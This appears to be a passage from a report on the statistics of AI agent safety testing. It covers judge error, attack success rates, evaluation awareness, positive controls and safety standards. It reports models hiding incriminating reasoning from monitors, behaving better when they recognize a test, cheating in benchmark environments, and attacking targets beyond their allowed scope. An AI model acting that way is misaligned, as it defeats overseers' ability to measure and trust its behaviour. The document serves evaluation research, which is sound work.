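*Many Steps into One* uses a CUSUM to detect changes that nobody told the agent's operators about. At the lower threshold, three failures within about 257 episodes trigger the alarm. A robot that runs a million episodes a year would cause about 26 false alarms in that time at the lower threshold and three at the higher one.

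The chart responds only after several failures, so it cannot protect against a failure that must not occur even once. It also depends on what users ask for, and an agent may lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests long before anyone makes one. Princeton University recommends retesting agents at regular intervals to find such unnoticed declines, and a fixed set of safety tests can include requests that rarely come up in ordinary use.

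## Errors that more runs do not remove

Running more episodes narrows the interval around the failure rate that a test measures, but it does not correct errors that make this rate differ from the failure rate in deployment. The scorer may mislabel episodes, the test conditions may differ from those in deployment, or the agent may recognize the test and behave differently.

### When the scorer is wrong

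A simulator calculates a robot's cost exactly, but someone has to read a language model's answer to decide whether it is harmful. Developers often give this job to a *judge*, another language model that labels each episode safe or unsafe. The judge's *sensitivity* s is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* f is the share of safe episodes that it flags by mistake. If the agent's true failure rate is p, then

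flagged rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of episodes fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe episodes. It will flag 1.09% of episodes, about eleven times the true failure rate, and only about 8% of the flagged episodes will be failures.

Judges that look accurate can have this problem. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 responses.

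| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 90.8% of responses, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 14%. Humans considered 37% of this sample unsafe and the judge flagged 45%, so it overstated the unsafe rate only modestly. But if the same judge scored a model that fails 1% of the time, it would flag 14.5% of responses, and only about 7% of those flags would be correct.

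False alarms are easier to fix than missed failures, because people can reread every flagged episode. In 10,000 episodes, the judge in the first example would flag about 109, and a reviewer could pick out the nine real failures among them but would not find any that the judge missed.

If the judge flags a fraction s of failures and the upper bound on the flagged rate is u, the true failure rate could be as high as u/s. With a judge that misses half of all failures, 299 episodes without a flag therefore give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. The developer also has to estimate s. If the judge caught 10 of 20 known failures, s could be as low as 27%. Splitting the 5% risk of error between the two estimates then gives an upper bound of 4.5%.

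### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who knows s and f can solve the formula for p:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges. People first label a calibration set, which gives estimates of s and f. With m₁ labeled failures, m₀ labeled safe episodes, n test episodes and a flagged rate F, the variance of the corrected rate is about

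[ F(1 − F)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

More test episodes shrink only the first term, and when failures are rare, the last term usually matters most. In the example with a 0.1% failure rate, 500 labeled safe episodes leave a standard error of at least 0.5 percentage points, five times the failure rate itself. Reducing it to 0.05 points takes about 50,000 labeled safe episodes. Counting the failures among 50,000 human-labeled episodes would give a standard error of 0.014 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

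*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when a judge is worth using to certify that a model meets a limit. The test converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about s and f. For the judge in the example, a 1% limit on failures becomes a 1.89% limit on flags before that allowance. If the agent's failure rate is close to the limit, the condition implies that this judge helps only for limits above about 1.4%. Feng and colleagues' simulations used a 25% limit with 100 human labels, and they warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures. With a failure rate of 1%, 100 labels would contain about one failure, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

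*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels instead. It adjusts the labeled set's failure rate according to how much more often the judge flags failures in the test set than in the labeled set, giving little weight to a poor judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found such methods more precise than Rogan–Gladen in simulations, though the lowest rate it simulated was 10%. Lee and colleagues note that these methods can become biased when the labeled set differs from the test set, while Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the judge's error rates stay the same.

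Those error rates often change from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarizes a judge's quality by s − f, the denominator of the correction. If s − f is 0.1, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In the biology comparisons, using one calibration for both models could produce a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. Fiedler therefore advises checking the judge separately on each model before sharing a calibration.

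Human labels contain mistakes too. Suppose 0.1% of episodes fail and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of safe episodes as failures. About ten of every eleven labeled failures will then be safe episodes, so the judge's apparent sensitivity will mostly reflect how often it flags safe ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known human error rates. The correction assumes that the judge and the reviewers err independently, which is unlikely for answers ambiguous enough to mislead both.

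### Attack success rates

An *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets a model to comply with. Researchers use it to rank models and attack methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these rankings compare different quantities or rely on judges that make more errors on one side of the comparison.

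In one of their examples, two models each comply with half of the attacks, and a judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, which gives a measured attack success rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. Equal accuracy on both models is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

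Studies also count success differently. One published comparison reported an 89% success rate for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called GCG. It used one response per request for GCG but generated 392 for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

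Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly random. Repetition alone produced at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, although that study used a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The team considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

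Repetition also gives the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that gives 392 safe answers has a 98% chance of at least one false flag. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The answers came from five attacks on four models. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterward.

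Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample, which selects for difficult cases, so the result does not show that judges are useless in general. For the same reason, the sample cannot be used to estimate how many harmful answers that judge missed. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

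### A test unlike deployment

Even with a perfect scorer, a bound applies only to the distribution of episodes in the test, as with perturbations. Suppose the hazard-zone robot always fails in narrow corridors, which make up 0.5% of the test layouts but 30% of the owner's building. The robot has a 22% chance of completing 299 test episodes without a failure, but it would fail in 30% of episodes in the building.

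Kaur gives the general argument. An agent's failures may all occur in conditions that are extremely rare in the test but make up nearly all of its use. A test without failures therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the developer makes an assumption that links the two. One possible assumption is that no condition is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. In that case,

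failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in the test

In the corridor example, w is at least 60, so a 1% bound from the test becomes a bound of at least 60% in the owner's building.

To measure how much benchmarks differ from real use, Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two measures of text similarity gave 0.18 and 0.19 for prompts within the benchmarks, but about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries.

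The real queries came from ordinary users, so this comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show this.

A developer can reduce the problem by testing each kind of use separately and weighting each bound by that use's share of requests. If 95% of requests are ordinary, with a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and 5% are attacks, with a failure rate of at most 10%, the overall rate is at most about 0.6%. If attacks later make up 20% of requests, the bound rises to about 2.1% even though the model has not changed.

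Another approach is to replay real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. A judge trying to tell Astra's simulated turns from the original ones picked the simulated turn as real 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI cautions that employees' tasks differ from customers'.

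The monitor may also miss more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's, because it relies partly on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor raised no false alarms and its sensitivity for Astra was 47% of its sensitivity for Sol, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

### Agents that recognize a test

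*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can affect behavior. A model may have picked up habits that happen to fit test-like prompts, or it may pursue different goals depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. In the second case, no finite set of tests that the model can recognize can determine how it behaves elsewhere.

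Suppose an agent recognizes a share a of the test episodes and never misbehaves in those. If its failure rate in other episodes is p, then

measured failure rate = (1 − a)·p

Recognition therefore has the same effect as a judge that misses a fraction a of all failures. The bound from a clean test doubles if the agent recognizes half of the episodes and becomes 100 times as high if it recognizes 99% of them.

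Testers can look in a model's unprompted writing for signs that it recognizes a test, or ask it to tell test records from real ones. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses both methods. OpenAI's system card reports figures from the first method, some of them from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Anthropic instead looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, and counts a transcript if those signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic's figures below come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

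| Test | Model | Share with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, second-highest reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research, second-highest reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Anthropic's behavioral audit | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
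| Anthropic's behavioral audit | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Anthropic's behavioral audit | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The newest model has the highest figure in each test, and recognition was much less common when OpenAI replayed real tasks. Figures from different tests are not comparable because the methods differ. The figures may also be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

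There is much less evidence about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. According to cheema, Anthropic's card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Apollo saw little misbehavior from Astra, but concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because Astra recognized so many of the tests. When OpenAI dropped every task in the Codex replay in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra's advantage over Sol barely changed, from 53% fewer serious flags to about 57% fewer. Recognition could therefore explain this advantage only if the models recognized tests without saying so.

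A more direct method is to tell the agent that it is in a test. In November 2026, peralice tried this in an environment that tempts agents to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" lowered the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

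If recognition had the same effect in other tests, those tests would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. That is a large assumption, because the result comes from one environment and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well. But the model may sometimes have recognized the test without being told, and then the full effect of recognition would be larger. The direction of the effect agrees with earlier experiments by Apollo and OpenAI. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarizes them as showing that removing models' awareness of a test reliably increased misbehavior.

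Recognizing a test can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, these rates overstate the risk in real use. The institute has not yet established how much this reasoning influenced Astra's actions.

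### Positive controls

A test may find no failures because it cannot detect them. To rule this out, the tester has to run the same test on a *positive control*, a model known to have the problem. If the test finds the problem in ten out of ten such models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 74%.

A positive control can reveal the combined effect of several errors. Suppose a control model misbehaves in 5% of episodes in ordinary use, but the test finds misbehavior in only 1%. The test has missed four-fifths of the failures because of the combined effects of the choice of prompts, the judge and the model's recognition of the test. If the test misses the same share of a new model's failures, a result with no observed failures that seems to support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate supports a limit of only 5%.

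Sol served as a positive control in one of OpenAI's tests of Astra. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can catch a model that cheats, but not that it would catch Astra, which might recognize the trap more often or respond to it differently. OpenAI also notes that the test used only two planted services, so it is limited evidence about other situations.

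A tester also needs to know how often the test flags acceptable models. In Kaur's example of a skilled team that succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, one failed campaign gave a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If the team succeeded against 85% of them, even five failed campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence of safety than that one, with a combined ratio of 0.13.

According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous capabilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those capabilities. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because developers can rarely be sure that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

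Positive controls depend on the assumption that the test works as well on the new model as on the control, which is similar to the milestone method's transport assumption. A model trained to misbehave openly may be much easier to catch than one that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The control should therefore be at least as good at recognizing tests as the model it stands in for.

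## What safety standards and published evaluations require and report

Long before anyone tested language models, engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and aircraft controls were working out how much failure-free operation they needed to support a claimed failure rate. Their standards set numerical targets, whereas current guidance for AI evaluators asks for adequate samples and honest reporting but lets evaluators choose the numbers.

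### Failure-rate targets for safety equipment

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Engineers determine the level by working out how much the system has to reduce the risk of an accident. The level limits dangerous failures per demand (an occasion on which the system should act) for systems that rarely have to act, and dangerous failures per hour for systems that act often or continuously.

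An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free operation would support each level for existing software. The figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million |
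| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

These are the zero-failure bounds for the upper end of each range. The annex also requires that the demands have the same distribution as in real operation, that the runs be independent, and that the tester be able to detect every failure. Tests of language models often violate all three conditions.

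In the per-demand column, 299 clean episodes correspond roughly to SIL 2, and a clean result on all 2,100 items of the largest test suite Kaur examined would fall short of SIL 3. Such a result alone would not give an agent a SIL, because the standard also regulates how engineers specify, design and check a system. For software, it relies mostly on those requirements. A software fault causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, so the failure rate depends on how often they occur rather than on wear, as with a valve.

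### Where testing runs out

The last entry in the table, 300 million hours, is about 34,000 years. In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot establish reliability at that level or beyond. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

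Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate and a system then runs for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of surviving another t hours. For a 99% chance of surviving the next year, it must first run for 99 years without failing. A strong prior shortens the test, but the result then depends almost entirely on the prior. A thousand failure-free hours barely help to distinguish a system that fails once in a million hours from one that fails once in a billion, because even the first would run that long without failing 99.9% of the time.

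Combining two less reliable parts could get around the problem, but the combined failure rate depends on whether the parts fail independently. If an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000 and a separate monitor misses one failure out of 1,000, harm gets through once in a million episodes, provided the monitor's misses are unrelated to the kind of failure. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent method in aviation, which compares the outputs of several independently written programs, and objected that nobody could verify that the programs failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found in an experiment that separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

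The same difficulty applies to the agent and monitor. To show that the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 real failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the agent fails once per 1,000 episodes, collecting that many failures takes about three million episodes, as many as testing the agent and monitor together. The tester could use artificial failures instead, but would have to assume that the monitor catches real ones equally well. If the agent and monitor share a weakness and the monitor misses 1% of failures instead of 0.1%, harm gets through ten times as often as planned.

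Airlines nonetheless fly aircraft that depend on software, because regulators accept other evidence, including how engineers wrote and reviewed the code. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody had a way to turn that evidence into a justified failure rate of one in a billion, and that designers should consider this when deciding how much to depend on software. They did not claim that such software is unsafe.

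### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, applied the same arithmetic to a learning system, the self-driving car. They calculated how far such cars would have to drive to support different claims. For every 100 million miles, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
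|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' fatality rate before they went on sale.

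Commercial fleets have since driven enough miles to answer some of the easier questions. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, with a 95% interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a reduction.

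The same miles provide almost no evidence about deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a driver no safer than average would have a better than even chance of causing none. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million that would be needed even with no deaths. Waymo also updated its software during that time, so the record covers a series of versions.

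Researchers can reach a conclusion sooner by counting a more common event, such as a minor crash, but they need evidence that it predicts the event they care about. Kaur draws the same lesson from medicine, where a trial can use a substitute measure only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients who will take the drug. For a language-model agent, attempts to issue a forbidden command may be common enough to count, but an agent that makes fewer attempts might still do more damage with each one.

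### What current AI guidance asks for

NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, on January 30, 2026. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Its companion, NIST AI 800-3, explains how to calculate the confidence intervals.

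Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of trials per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated trials a basic requirement, because two models can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. A developer can fix or block the first model's known failures, but has no fixed list of failures to address in the second. The comment also asks evaluators to report worst-case results and the severity of failures, and not to present a single run as proof that an agent is reliable.

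Five runs per task, as in the study, are enough to expose very erratic agents, but an agent that fails a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of completing all five. Requiring five runs would therefore help measure consistency but would not show that an agent's failure rate on any one task is low.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies that evaluate AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July, still cites the January draft of NIST AI 800-2. It advises outside evaluators to choose enough items and trials to balance statistical power against their budget, and to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It leaves open whether cheaper, smaller versions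 of a test are acceptable. The guidance deals mainly with tests of capability. It does not cover agent tests or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, both of which are central to the safety claims discussed here. Many of its practices also apply to agents, however.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, finalized on July 10, 2025, covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Companies do not have to sign it, but regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the matching duties in the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

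The code requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three parts:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Evaluators may show this with large enough samples, measurements of statistical significance and power, and repeated tests under different conditions.
- External validity: the results can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test. Evaluators may show this by documenting how the test differs from real use and how varied it is.
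- Reproducibility: other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The code does not specify a sample size, confidence level or number of repeats. It lists the methods as examples, so a company may be able to demonstrate internal validity without a power calculation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from test design to documentation, that could fill some of these gaps.

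Outsiders may also see too little to check the statistics. Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so the regulator could recalculate an interval. A customer could not, because the public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

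### What recent behavioral tests support

The sample sizes in four evaluations described earlier, from late 2025 and 2026, support very different claims. The last column gives one-sided 95% upper bounds, except for the two-sided interval in the third row, all calculated assuming independent runs.

| Evaluation | Sample | Failures | What the count supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 tasks, one new turn each | 34 flagged turns | The monitor flags at most 0.084% of such turns |
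| UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges with Astra, instructions more explicitly ruling out internet use | 500 runs | 2 runs with outside attacks | At most 1.3% of such runs |
| Li and colleagues' test of pressure to break rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 scenarios, 80 runs | 35 runs with misconduct | 33% to 55% of such runs |
| Rabanser and colleagues' airline tasks | 26 tasks, five runs each | Differs by model | At most 10.9% of similar tasks, if none has a violation |

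OpenAI's replay is the only one large enough to support a limit below 0.1%. With no flags, it would have supported a limit of about one in 18,000. The comparison with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is fairly strong too. Sol had 73 flagged turns, and treating the flags as independent gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction. But these figures are based on flags, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's.

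The UK institute's clearest finding is that attacks fell from 12% of runs to 0.4% when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use. Chance cannot plausibly explain this drop. The individual rates are less certain than they look if many runs repeated the same challenge, and they may also reflect Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated.

Li and colleagues' benchmark can show that misconduct is common but not that it is rare. If both runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 80 runs would provide only as much information as 40, and the interval for Gemini would widen to about 30% to 59%. A model with no misconduct in 80 runs could still have a true misconduct rate of 3.7%, or 7.2% if only the 40 scenarios count as independent. The airline tasks have the same limitation.

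Each evaluation tested finished models, so none supports a claim about how safe another training run would be.

### A review of nine public disclosures

Any reader can calculate such bounds if the evaluator publishes the counts. Kaur looked for these counts in nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude 4 system card of May 2025. Only one result for a yes-or-no harm rate included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported the correlation between related trials, which a reader needs to interpret the count. Kaur calls the review preliminary. Both of the 2026 tests of Astra in the table do have exact counts.

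Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. The fields cover:

- the threat, the testing procedure and the unit that counts as one trial
- the number of trials, failures and answers per prompt, and the correlation between related answers
- the exact upper bound, and a second bound that allows for the correlation
- the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its power to detect it
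- how often the procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one
- how well the test covers real use, reworded requests and new kinds of attack
- the strongest claim that the result supports

Suppose a developer tries 400 harmful requests five times each and gets no harmful answers. A report of "no failures in 2,000 trials" implies an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.1, a beta-binomial model raises the bound to about 0.18%. If every request always produces the same result, there are effectively only 400 trials and the bound is 0.75%. With the template, the reader would know which of these figures to use.

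A laboratory that runs an evaluation already has the required counts, but other fields take extra work. Kaur writes that the laboratory already holds all the required data, but the two elicitation rates require reference models, and coverage of real use requires a sample of real requests. A developer who cannot complete those fields can still publish the unit of a trial, the number of trials, the number of failures and the number of repeats per prompt. These four items take almost no extra work to report, and readers can use them to check the basic claim.

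A template also cannot prevent a developer from running several tests and publishing only the best result. Kaur therefore recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before testing. Independent bodies would keep some test items private, and outside evaluators would judge whether the test design could support the claim.

### Fixed sample sizes or requirements tied to the claim

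A regulator could go further and require a fixed number of trials for every safety test, but this could be expensive. Some agent tasks cost $200 each, and at that price 299 clean episodes cost about $60,000 and 2,995 cost about $600,000. Spending that much would be wasteful for an agent whose worst mistake is missorting photos, while even 2,995 episodes would be far too few for an agent that could disable a power grid.

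A developer could also meet a fixed number of prompts with a test that reveals very little. If the rule requires 500 prompts, the developer could write ten and have a program reword each one 50 times. With a correlation of 0.9 between rewordings of the same prompt, the 500 prompts would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The developer could also comply by choosing easy prompts.

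NIST also seems to worry about uniform tests. Its draft NIST AI 200-2 helps organizations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But with complete freedom, a developer can call any sample large enough.

Tying the amount of testing required to the strength of the claim avoids much of this. IEC 61508 already does so, requiring a thousand times as much failure-free operation for SIL 4 as for SIL 1. Kaur's version starts with an upper bound on the harm rate, which a developer can publish after any number of trials. When the harm rate in question is 0.1%, halving the odds of the riskier hypothesis takes 1,386 clean trials. A small company can comply with only 100 clean trials, but it must report that its upper bound is 3%.

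A developer that chooses its own claim could honestly report a bound of 3% and still release an agent that needs a bound of 0.01%. Under IEC 61508, the analysis of possible accidents determines the required level, whereas companies that sign the EU's code define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A rule tied to the claim therefore protects the public only if someone other than the developer can reject a claim that is too weak for the intended use.

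Sometimes no affordable test can support the necessary claim. In that case, Kaur's template calls for the developer to state that a clean result cannot establish safety and to identify the other evidence behind the decision to release the model.
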